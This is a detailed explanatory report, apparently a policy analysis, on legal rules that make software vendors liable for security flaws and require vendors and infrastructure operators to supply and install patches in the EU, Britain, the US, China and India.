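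Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. This could help a victim who cannot show whether an attacker used the flaw or a stolen password. In technically complex cases, a claimant who faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect, or that it caused the damage, needs to show only that the disputed point is likely. The vendor can rebut all of these presumptions, for instance with logs showing that the attacker used a stolen password.

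### What a householder and a water company can claim

If a flaw in a home storage device lets an attacker destroy a householder's family photographs, the householder can claim the cost of recovering the files, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data. There may be no financial loss to claim if a backup can be restored for free. Whether the householder can also claim compensation for distress depends on national law.

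The directive does not cover destroyed data that the householder also uses for work, even occasionally, whereas it excludes physical property only if the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes. If a freelance designer's laptop is ruined and she also used it privately, she could therefore claim for the laptop but not for the client files on it.

The householder cannot claim for the defective storage device itself. The laptop may also be excluded if its maker built in the flawed software, because the directive does not cover damage that a component does to the product containing it. If the householder had added the faulty program separately, the laptop would usually count as other property.

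Such claims will often be small. The 1985 directive excluded the first €500 of property damage, but the new one has no minimum. Few people would go to court alone over a few hundred euros, but EU law allows consumer organisations to bring representative actions on behalf of many victims.

If an attacker uses a software flaw to shut down a water company's control system and the company loses €10 million in revenue, it has no claim under the directive. Only natural persons, not companies, have a right to compensation, and the directive does not cover pure economic loss, such as lost revenue on its own. The company could not claim for wrecked pumps either, though an American utility might recover that loss in tort.

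| Loss | Householder | Water company |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or illness | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm | Not applicable |
| Destroyed data | Yes, if not used for professional purposes | No |
| Damaged equipment | Yes, unless it is the defective product itself, was damaged by its own built-in component, or is used only for work | No |
| Lost income or revenue | Only if it results from damage that the directive covers | No |
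| Leaked personal data | No, but data protection law may allow a claim | No |

The company keeps any rights it has under its contract and other national law, including the law of negligence. Its customers may be in a better position, because residents can claim against the maker of the defective control software if they fall ill because an attacker has changed the chemical dosing. They cannot claim if they only lose a day's pay because the taps are dry.

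The water company might also be strictly liable to those residents if contaminated water made them ill, even though a criminal had caused the contamination. The European Union lists water among the raw materials that count as products, so a company that treats and sells water is probably its manufacturer. If the company had to pay, it could try to recover the money from the software vendor under national law. But the vendor could still rely on the liability cap in its licence, because the ban on limiting liability by contract protects only the injured person.

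### Which countries have adopted the directive

Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reported in August that three of the 27 had done so. Hungary's parliament adopted its law on 16 December 2025, Lithuania's followed on 25 June 2026, and Croatia's law dates from 7 July. Twelve other states had drafts. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along and expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven states, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

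A householder in a country that misses the deadline for implementing the directive will find it harder to bring a claim. EU directives generally do not give one private party rights against another until national law implements them, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. The householder might also sue the state for failing to implement it.

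EU member states have little freedom to change the rules, but *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) describes some differences between their drafts. Finland's draft has no development risk defence, so a Finnish claimant could win even if nobody could have discovered the flaw. The German and Slovak drafts omit a rule for small software firms whose code another company builds into a larger product. The rule lets the two firms agree that the larger product's maker will not seek repayment from the software firm after compensating a victim. Germany considers the rule unnecessary because its contract law already allows such agreements.

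The directive will also take years to cover much of the software in use, because products that went on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules. (The directive as first published would have started a day later, but Reed Smith reports that the EU has corrected the date.) A large enough update might bring an older product under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

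### British law today

Great Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's 1985 directive. The Act imposes strict liability for defective products, but Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes its scope as physical products supplied to consumers. Software built into a device can make the device defective. It is unclear whether the Act covers a downloaded program, because it defines products as goods or electricity and does not mention software.

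Even if a court accepted that a download was a product, the Act would help few victims of an attack. It covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, and does not mention data. Courts also judge whether a product was defective when it was supplied. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) raises the concern that this may leave people without a claim for latent defects in new technologies. It would be hard to argue under the Act that a program safe enough when sold became defective because its vendor later stopped patching it.

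British organisations have one advantage over American ones because, under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, courts can strike down an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms, even between businesses. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a faulty program led a council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low, at a cost of about £1.3 million. The courts refused to apply a £100,000 cap, and the council recovered most of its loss. Courts have since been more willing to uphold caps between companies of similar bargaining power, but a small British water company would still have a better chance with this argument than with a product liability claim.

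Northern Ireland is an exception within the United Kingdom because it still follows some EU rules on goods after Brexit. According to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, it will adopt the new directive by 9 December 2026. A householder in Belfast could then have a claim for destroyed files that one in Liverpool would not have.

### British proposals

British parliamentarians have been asking for vendor liability for almost 20 years. In 2007 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's report *Personal Internet Security* recommended that the government explore the idea at European level. The committee wanted vendors to be liable at first only where a claimant could show negligence, regardless of the licence terms, with a fuller system to follow as the industry matured. The government did not take this up, and Britain came to rely on voluntary codes for most software. The main exception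 is consumer smart devices, which have had to meet basic security requirements under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act since 2024.

In November 2025 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee named the lack of vendor liability among the most pressing threats to Britain's economic and national security (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The committee urged ministers to make a voluntary code of practice on software security legally binding, with penalties for companies that do not comply. Such penalties would not by themselves compensate a careless vendor's customers.

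The most detailed proposals come from the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales. It opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. In *Product liability*, the Commission provisionally proposes to treat software as a product however the customer receives it, and to compensate people for destroyed or corrupted data. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and cover for property that people use both privately and professionally.

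These ideas would bring Britain close to the EU, but the Commission's headline proposals do not include missing security updates. The Commission would keep the existing defences and update them for digital products. If the updated defences still let a vendor escape liability by proving that its product was safe on the day of sale, British claimants would lack one of the directive's main benefits.

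The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. The government would then have to accept the recommendations and Parliament would have to pass a law, so a change before 2028 is unlikely.

The government made a broader but vaguer commitment in its budget of 28 October 2026, promising to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and to "consider where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin calls this a British government's first formal pledge to examine that question, though it takes up one bullet point in a 166-page document. Ministers have not said which department will run the consultation, or whether they are considering a right to sue, legal obligations on vendors, or both. Officials are expected to seek rules compatible with the EU's, so that companies need not meet two sets of requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for large vendors, has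 lobbied against such measures.

For infrastructure operators, the budget consultation could matter more than the Law Commission's review. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, and the losses fell mostly on businesses. The Law Commission is reforming a law that compensates consumers, so its proposals would not cover a company's lost production or a utility's lost revenue, even if a software flaw caused them.

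## Which laws require vendors to supply security patches?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the broadest law that requires vendors to supply security patches. From 11 December 2027, when its main duties start, vendors will have to supply free patches for most new products, usually for at least five years. China has required vendors to fix flaws since 2021 but sets no minimum period. The main American statute covers only medical devices. British law requires vendors of consumer devices to state how long they will provide updates, but doesn't require them to provide any.

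### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The act applies to hardware and software that people will foreseeably connect to a device or network. An indirect connection is enough, so the act covers a pump controller that exchanges data only with another machine in the same plant. It also covers operating systems, routers and the programs that run telephone networks. It covers these products whenever they are sold in the EU, wherever the vendor is based, and importers must check that what they bring in complies.

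The act excludes some products that have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices, cars, certified aviation products and marine equipment. A hospital's MRI scanner is therefore excluded, but the act covers the copy of Windows that the scanner's maker buys from Microsoft. EU medical device rules do require manufacturers to manage security risks, but they set no minimum period for patches. The act also excludes products made exclusively for defence or national security, and software that a public body writes for its own use.

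A cloud service is covered only if the vendor is responsible for its design and the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. A utility's billing system that runs entirely on the supplier's servers is usually not covered. This gap matters less than it seems because the supplier, not the utility, installs the patches.

Volunteers who publish open-source code without making money from it have no duties under the act, and the organisations that support such projects have light ones. But a vendor that builds open-source code into a commercial product must handle flaws in that code as if the vendor had written it. The vendor must also report the flaws to the code's maintainer and share any fixes it develops. If the act had applied in 2021, every vendor with Log4j in a supported product would have had to fix the flaw found in Log4j that year.

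### What vendors must do about a flaw

Vendors must "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risk each one poses. The act does not specify a number of days, whereas CERT/CC gives vendors 45 days before it publishes a flaw. A fixed deadline would be easier to enforce, but it would treat a trivial printer bug like a flaw in a power station's safety system, where a hasty patch could cause an outage. Under the act's wording, a vendor that took three months could argue that it needed the time for testing, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was true.

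The patch must be free and come with an advisory that tells users what to do. Where technically feasible, the vendor must release it separately from new features. A patch that changes less is easier to test, which should help operators who put off updates for fear of breaking something. Once a patch is out, the vendor must publish details of the flaw, but it may wait until users have had a chance to install the patch if publishing sooner would be too dangerous. This largely rules out fixing flaws without disclosing them, which CISA advises against.

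Vendors may charge for patches to a tailor-made product if the business customer agrees. This exception matters to infrastructure operators because suppliers often adapt control systems to a particular plant. The European Union describes the exception as covering products fitted to a particular purpose for a particular business user, so a standard product with a few custom settings probably doesn't qualify, though a vendor might claim it does.

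National authorities can order a vendor to correct a product or take it off the market. They can also fine the vendor up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a vendor with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €500 million. An operator that had suffered an attack would receive none of this money, but it might benefit indirectly because the threat of a fine gives vendors a reason to write patches.

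### Reports of exploited flaws

The act's reporting rules already apply. Since 11 September 2026, a vendor that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a patch or workaround becoming available. Similar deadlines apply to severe incidents, such as an attacker hiding malicious code in a vendor's updates, as Russian intelligence did at SolarWinds. For these, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

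The vendor files each report once, on a shared platform. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the platform passes it to the vendor's national incident response team, to the teams of other countries where the product is available, and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The vendor must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If the vendor is slow to do so, the authorities may tell users instead.

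The reporting duty covers products already on the market, but the duty to patch does not. If attackers exploit a flaw in a controller sold in 2015, the vendor must report it within 24 hours of finding out but does not have to write a patch. If nobody produces a patch or workaround, the final report never falls due, although the authorities can ask for interim updates. Vendors do not have to report exploitation they already knew about before 11 September, according to European Commission guidance from July (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

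These reports can describe unfixed flaws, which makes the platform an attractive target for spies and criminals. The act therefore lets a national team delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, for example when the vendor is about to release a patch. In rarer cases, even ENISA receives only an outline at first.

There is little evidence yet of how well the CRA's reporting platform works. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on 14 September that it was live. Neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have published how many reports the platform has received since then. The Commission must send its assessment of the platform to the European Parliament and member states by 11 September 2028.

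The EU may change its reporting rules before that. The Commission has proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, for the cyber incident reports that various EU laws require. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several member states oppose the system because they consider it too complex and a possible risk to national security. Member states agreed a common position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but still have to negotiate with the Parliament. For now, the act's reporting deadlines and its main start date of December 2027 stand.

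### A controller that runs for 20 years

Suppose a vendor sells a water company a pump controller in 2028, and both expect it to run until 2048. The vendor must make sure that the controller has no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market, and must state the month and year in which support will end. Vendors may assess their own compliance for most products, but firewalls and some other sensitive products need an independent check. This vendor can assess its own compliance because the final list of products needing closer scrutiny leaves out industrial control systems, which the Commission's original 2022 proposal had included.

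The vendor's duty to patch the controller depends on when the vendor first supplied it. If the vendor delivered it to a distributor in November 2027 and the water company bought it in 2028, the controller still counts as an older product, so the vendor has no duty to patch it.

The vendor must provide support for at least five years, and the support period must reflect how long people are expected to use the product, given its nature and what users can reasonably expect. The European Union gives industrial control systems as an example of products that often stay in use for significantly longer than five years. On that reading, support should last until about 2048.

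However, the vendor sets the period itself and can use several of the act's criteria to argue for a shorter one. The vendor may consider how long competitors support similar products and how long its own suppliers will support the main components. The period must also be proportionate. A product with a life of under five years needs support that "corresponds" to its expected use, but for other products the period only has to "reflect" it, which may leave more room for judgment. If the controller runs on an operating system that its supplier will patch for ten years, the vendor might cite that limit to justify ending support in 2038.

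The vendor must record its reasons, and a regulator can ask to see them. If market data show that vendors of a type of product are setting inadequate support periods, the Commission can impose a longer minimum for that type. Until regulators or courts rule on a similar case, neither the vendor nor the water company can be sure whether the 2038 date is lawful.

If it is, the water company will be in the following position:

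| Year | What happens | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | A researcher finds a serious flaw | Supply a free patch without delay |
| 2037 | The vendor issues one of its last patches | Keep that patch available until 2047 |
| 2038 | Support ends | Notify users, where technically feasible |
| 2040 | Attackers exploit a new flaw | Report the attacks and inform users, but not write a patch |
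| 2048 | The water company replaces the controller | Nothing |

The vendor's liability for injuries would also mostly end in 2038, because of the Product Liability Directive's ten-year limit. For the controller's last ten years, the water company would have to isolate it from the network, pay for extended support if the vendor offered any, or replace it early. The act says only that vendors should consider releasing the source code of old products to the public or to another company that will maintain them.

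Support can also stop before the announced date. A vendor that goes out of business must warn regulators and, as far as possible, its users, but the act does not require it to find someone else to supply patches. A vendor can also stop patching an old version of a software product if users can move to the latest version without paying for it or for changes to the hardware or software they run it on. A water company that would have to buy new computers for the upgrade could insist on patches for the version it has.

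The act prevents member states from adding their own security requirements for selling products, but it lets them set stricter rules for buying and using those products. A member state could therefore require water companies to buy only controllers that come with 20 years of patches, provided the rule was necessary and proportionate. Vendors would probably charge more for such controllers, and water customers would pay at least part of the increase.

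The water company will have to install each patch itself. The act generally calls for products to offer automatic updates, but not in industrial settings where an update could interrupt operations.

### Medical devices in the United States

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act imposes a comparable duty for medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company seeking Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance or approval for such a device must submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of its software components. The company must also make patches available on a regular and justified schedule for ordinary flaws, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks.

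Section 524B grew out of the PATCH Act, a bill that Senators Bill Cassidy and Tammy Baldwin introduced in 2022. The bill did not pass on its own, but Congress put much of it into a large spending law that December, and the new duties took effect in March 2023. Section 524B omits the bill's reference to security throughout a device's lifecycle and sets no minimum number of years for patches.

The FDA has more power before sale than most product regulators because companies cannot sell these devices without its authorization. It can reject an application that lacks a credible patching plan. Failing to supply the patches later also violates federal law.

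But the section does not apply to devices submitted to the FDA before 29 March 2023, unless the maker changes the device enough to need a new review. Hospitals keep scanners for a decade or more, so many scanners in use are exempt. The section also does not cover a hospital's ordinary computers. If WannaCry struck an American hospital today, the maker of a recently approved scanner would have to patch it, but the section would not require Microsoft to patch Windows on the hospital's office computers.

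### Britain and China

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 is much weaker because it lets manufacturers choose how long they supply security updates. Since April 2024, makers of consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network have had to publish the minimum period for which they will supply updates, avoid universal default passwords and provide a contact for vulnerability reports. The regulator can fine a company that breaks these rules up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

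The theory is that buyers will compare support periods and choose products with longer ones. That may work for doorbell cameras, if shoppers look at the information, but it does nothing for infrastructure, because the law does not cover equipment sold only to businesses, such as industrial controllers. British utilities may still benefit from the EU's rules, since a vendor that has to write a patch for its customers in France has little reason to withhold it from customers in England.

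China's rules are broader. Its *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021, require vendors of network hardware and software to verify a flaw immediately, fix it promptly and help affected users. As in the EU, the rules don't define "promptly" as a fixed number of days. China's Cybersecurity Law separately forbids vendors to stop security maintenance during the period set by law or agreed with the customer.

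The Chinese rules are better known for requiring vendors to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. The EU requires reports only when there is reliable evidence of an attack, and its law excludes flaws that researchers find in good faith. China also bars its researchers from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's vendor.

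Critics fear that the Chinese government uses these reports to find flaws it can exploit. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to greater use of zero-days by Chinese state-backed hackers. The timing is only circumstantial evidence for this, since those groups were already finding zero-days by other means. The ministry takes reporting seriously. In December 2021 it suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, after an Alibaba engineer told Log4j's maintainers about the flaw and the company did not promptly tell the ministry.

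### Selling to the US government

The US government can also impose duties on vendors through its purchasing. After the SolarWinds attack, President Biden ordered agencies in 2021 to buy software only from companies that followed secure development practices. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* reports that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, turned this into a requirement in September 2022, and that the White House approved a standard form in March 2024. By signing the form, a vendor attested, among other things, that it ran a vulnerability disclosure programme and dealt with reported flaws in a timely fashion.

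The duty to patch was weak because the form set no deadline or support period. It was enforceable mainly through the False Claims Act, under which the government or a whistleblower could use the form against a vendor that signed it while ignoring serious flaws. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden ordered officials to write the requirement into federal purchasing regulations and to make vendors submit evidence.

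The Trump administration reversed both steps. In June 2025, it cancelled the January order's attestation provisions. Many in the industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the form, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). OMB withdrew the requirement itself on 23 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also argued that the policy had neglected insecure hardware and kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their needs.

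Some in the industry did not find the form a burden. Steve Lipner, who runs SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software development, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group's main concern was that the form covered too few of the recommended practices, and that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet them anyway. If he is right, the form required little extra work from careful vendors and may have changed little about how they worked. Its effect on careless vendors is hard to judge because it was compulsory for less than two years.

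Agencies may still use the form and may decide for themselves whether to ask for a list of software components, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). The law firm expects the new approach to create more uncertainty for vendors, which may now face different demands from different agencies. A 2020 statute on connected devices remains in force and generally bars agencies from buying devices that would prevent them from meeting federal security standards.

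### Infrastructure software that no duty covers

| Law | Products | Must the vendor supply patches? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products put on the market from 11 December 2027 | Yes, free and without delay | Expected time in use, usually at least five years |
| US section 524B | Internet-capable medical devices submitted to the FDA since March 2023 | Yes | No period stated |
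| UK Product Security Act | Consumer connected devices | No, only state a period | No minimum |
| China's 2021 rules | Network hardware and software | Yes, promptly | No minimum; other law or the contract may set a period |
| US federal purchasing | Software sold to federal agencies | Only if the agency asks for it | Depends on the contract |

No U.S. federal statute generally requires vendors to patch the software that runs waterworks, power stations or telephone networks. A vendor of water treatment software can end support whenever its contracts allow. California and Oregon require connected devices to have reasonable security features, but neither state's law mentions patches. Federal purchasing rules offer little help, since most utilities are private companies or belong to local governments. A large federal customer can still help utilities indirectly, because a vendor that writes a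 patch for the Pentagon will usually release it to everyone.

In Europe, the largest gap is equipment that is already installed. A controller that went on the market in November 2027, before the Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect, could run until 2047 without its vendor ever owing a patch under the act. The act would apply if someone substantially modified the controller after that date, but an ordinary security patch does not count as a substantial modification. This exclusion is sensible because a vendor that voluntarily patched an old product would otherwise take on all the act's duties for it.

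The act also doesn't cover software that an operator writes for itself, non-commercial open-source code that an operator installs directly, or any product whose support period has ended. An operator that depends on such software may be unable to require anyone to write a patch, even if the law requires the operator to keep its systems secure.

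## Which rules require infrastructure operators to install patches, and do they work?

Few infrastructure operators face a fixed legal deadline for installing a patch. The strictest deadlines, some as short as three days, apply only to civilian agencies of the US federal government. American power companies must deal with new patches in 35-day cycles, but they can write a mitigation plan instead of installing a patch. Pipeline and railway operators and most European utilities have more general duties and largely set their own timetables. US federal agencies fix more flaws on time than other organisations do, but researchers have not shown that the deadlines are the reason.

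### CISA's deadlines for federal agencies

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, replaced two older directives. BOD 19-02, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix the next most serious. BOD 22-01, from 2021, created the KEV catalogue and set a date for fixing each flaw in it. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a study by the security ratings company Bitsight, reports that CISA soon settled on deadlines of three weeks for most new entries, one week for some and six months for others.

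The new directive covers civilian systems that an agency runs or has someone else run, according to the text republished by the threat intelligence company Red Sky Alliance. It excludes national security systems and some systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It applies to contractors only through their contracts, which agencies now have to review. The directive therefore binds the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that runs dams, but not a city waterworks or a private power company. For everyone outside the federal government, it is only advice. CISA's acting director urged all the agency's partners to adopt similar policies, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

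The deadline for fixing a flaw depends on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected machine over the internet or another public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does the attacker gain total control of the software, or only partial control?

Each agency answers the first question for each machine, and CISA is supposed to publish answers to the other three for every flaw with a CVE number. But VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, finds that only 45.8% of these flaws have CISA's answers, so agencies have to work out the rest themselves.

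CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for all 16 combinations of answers:

| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |
| In KEV, internal | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
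| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, internal | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |

The forensic check is a search for signs that an attacker has already broken in. The time limit includes weekends and starts when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue, or when the agency finds it on a machine and records it on a shared federal dashboard, whichever comes first.

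Agencies have to meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive. CISA was already setting similar deadlines for individual flaws. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that CISA had given federal agencies until that Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

### Two flaws at a federal dam

Suppose an agency that runs dams finds a flaw in the gateway its engineers use to log in from home. The gateway is open to the internet, the flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, and an attacker can automate the attack and gain total control. The agency therefore has three days to fix the flaw and check for intruders. It would normally install a patch, but it could also retire the gateway.

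For many flaws, an agency can gain time by taking the machine off the internet, which the directive accepts as a mitigation. Doing so would not extend the deadline here, because a KEV flaw that is automatable and gives an attacker total control has a three-day deadline even on an internal machine. If the flaw gave only partial control, disconnecting the gateway would extend the deadline from three days to 14.

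The second flaw is in a program on an internal workstation. Nobody is known to have exploited it and an attacker could not automate the attack, but a successful attack would give total control. The agency can leave this flaw until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which in a dam's control room could be years away. If CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue before then, the agency will have 14 days to fix it.

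Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, thinks CISA is right to let agencies defer patching some flaws, because they would ignore an order to patch everything promptly. But he objects to how the directive ranks flaws. Three of its four criteria concern how likely somebody else is to find and use a flaw, so a deep design error in an internal system goes to the bottom of the list. Attackers can also read the criteria and infer where unfixed flaws probably remain. That is a real risk, but an attacker still has to get inside the network to use such a flaw, and the short deadlines for exposed machines are meant to prevent that.

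Sistany also explains why CISA can enforce a deadline that starts when an agency finds a flaw, even though such a rule would normally give the agency a reason to stop looking. Automated tools send data to the dashboard whether or not the agency plans to fix anything, so CISA can see if the agency looks for flaws less. This argument is weaker for agencies that have not automated their reporting, because they send in their own figures, every two weeks at first and every seven days under the directive's final phase.

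The directive imposes no fines. Each year, CISA reports agencies' progress to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the budget office and the National Cyber Director, who can pressure agencies that fall behind. CISA must also review the deadlines every year and consider whether to shorten them.

### Electricity, pipelines and railways

The main American patching rule for private infrastructure is CIP-007, a standard for the electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body with legal authority, writes the standard, and a federal commission approves it. A power company must check for new security patches at least every 35 days and decide which apply to its systems. Within another 35 days, it must install each one or write a dated plan to reduce the risk another way.

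If a vendor releases a patch the day after a company's check for new patches, the company can wait about 70 days before acting on it. Microsoft released its patch 59 days before WannaCry, so a power company could have complied with CIP-007 and still been vulnerable on the day of the attack. Carrying out a mitigation plan can take longer, because the standard requires a timetable but sets no maximum, and a senior manager can approve an extension.

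NERC can fine a company more than $1 million per violation per day. But CIP-007 covers only the more important control systems of large power stations and the transmission grid, and leaves out most local distribution networks. When a vendor ends support for a product, the power company's duty to install patches for it also ends, although other security standards still apply.

Pipeline and railway operators are required to install patches, but the rules set no fixed deadline. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline to the US East Coast. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security as well as airports, responded with directives for the most important pipelines and issued similar ones for railways in 2022. Operators must rank patches by urgency, give priority to flaws in the federal Known Exploited Vulnerabilities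 (KEV) catalog and set a timetable, all in a plan that TSA must approve. If a patch would severely disrupt an operator's control systems, it can use other safeguards but must describe them and say when they will be in place.

TSA issues these directives for limited periods and renews them, but in November 2024 it proposed permanent rules. American water systems have no comparable federal rule because the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its attempt at one in 2023.

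### Europe, Britain and India

The EU's NIS2 directive covers operators in energy, water, transport, health, telecoms and other sectors. It requires "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, including handling vulnerabilities, but sets no deadline for patching. Sistany describes this as a duty to have a procedure and follow it. A water company that left a serious flaw open for six months might be in breach, but a regulator would have to show that the delay was unreasonable.

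NIS2 binds operators through national laws, which member states had to pass by 17 October 2024. Many missed the deadline, and in May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of them. Under these laws, the maximum fine for the most important operators must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Companies can find it hard to work out what NIS2 requires in practice. Galvão, Coelho and Campos (*Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation*, 2026) helped a large European manufacturer turn the directive into technical measures. They had to index its provisions and compare them with the company's existing practices, because the legal text does not correspond directly to particular security controls. The Commission has issued more detailed rules for cloud companies, data centres and some other digital providers. These providers must install patches within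 a reasonable time or record why a patch would do more harm than good.

Britain's current rules, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, impose a similarly general duty on operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would also raise the maximum fine, currently £17 million, to 4% of worldwide turnover where that is higher. The bill sets no general patching deadline, but it would let ministers add more detailed requirements and order specific steps to protect national security. Its duties will not apply unless Parliament passes the bill and ministers bring them into force.

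British data protection law can also penalise poor patching, but only where personal data is involved. Nurse cites the London Borough of Hackney, which the Information Commissioner reprimanded after a data breach, partly for failing to make sure all its devices were being patched.

India's May 2026 guidance sets the shortest target, which is to patch within 12 hours "where feasible". The guidance is not binding, and an operator could argue that 12 hours was not feasible for a control system. Australia's cybersecurity agency recommends that businesses patch internet-facing services within two weeks, or within 48 hours if an exploit exists, according to Nurse.

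| Rule | Binding? | Time limit | Alternatives to a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOD 26-04 | Yes, on US federal civilian agencies | 3, 14 or 60 days, or next upgrade | Retiring the machine; disconnecting it can extend the deadline |
| NERC CIP-007 | Yes, on larger parts of the US grid | 35 days to evaluate, 35 more to act | A dated mitigation plan |
| TSA directives | Yes, on pipelines and railways that TSA selects | The operator's own timetable, with TSA approval | Other safeguards if a patch would severely disrupt operations |
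| NIS2 | Yes, through national law | None | Any appropriate and proportionate measure |
| UK 2018 regulations | Yes | None | Any appropriate and proportionate measure |
| UK bill | Not until it is in force | None in the bill | Depends on later regulations |
| India's 2026 guidance | No | 12 hours "where feasible" | No legal duty to patch |

### Do deadlines make operators patch faster?

Organisations in general are falling behind on patching. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that the share of KEV flaws fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%, while the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop puts the sample at more than 13,000 organisations. The delay matters because attackers now get into organisations most often by exploiting flaws, the method used in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied.

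The main reason seems to be the amount of work, since the median organisation had 50% more KEV flaws to patch than a year earlier. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) analysed more than a billion records that the security company Qualys contributed to Verizon's study. Counting each KEV flaw once for every machine it appeared on, the total grew by 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Organisations fixed more of these than ever, but 35% were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024.

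Abbasi also reports that the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days. This figure and Verizon's 43 days appear to measure different things. As Sistany points out, the nine-day figure covers only the repairs that organisations completed. Verizon's figure is for resolving a flaw fully, which takes longer when an organisation has many affected machines. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap. Qualys sells products for that purpose, but the workload is clearly growing whether or not those products are the answer.

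These figures show that organisations are short of capacity, but they are little evidence of whether deadlines work, because CISA's deadlines bound only federal agencies. Edwards compares those agencies with other organisations, using Bitsight's scans of more than a million organisations' internet-facing systems for about a fifth of the flaws in the KEV catalogue. Organisations met CISA's deadline for 40% of the flaws detected. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than others to meet it, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, other organisations fixed 34.2% on time. Agencies fixed 53.6%, so they missed almost half of those deadlines despite being bound by them.

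Edwards credits the directives with federal agencies' faster patching. That is plausible, but his study does not compare the agencies with their own record before 2021, and other factors could also explain their speed. CISA scans their systems and tells them what it finds. Many agencies are also large, and Edwards found that larger organisations fix flaws faster. State and local governments, which the directives do not bind, appear to be slower than federal agencies, but they also tend to have less money and fewer security staff.

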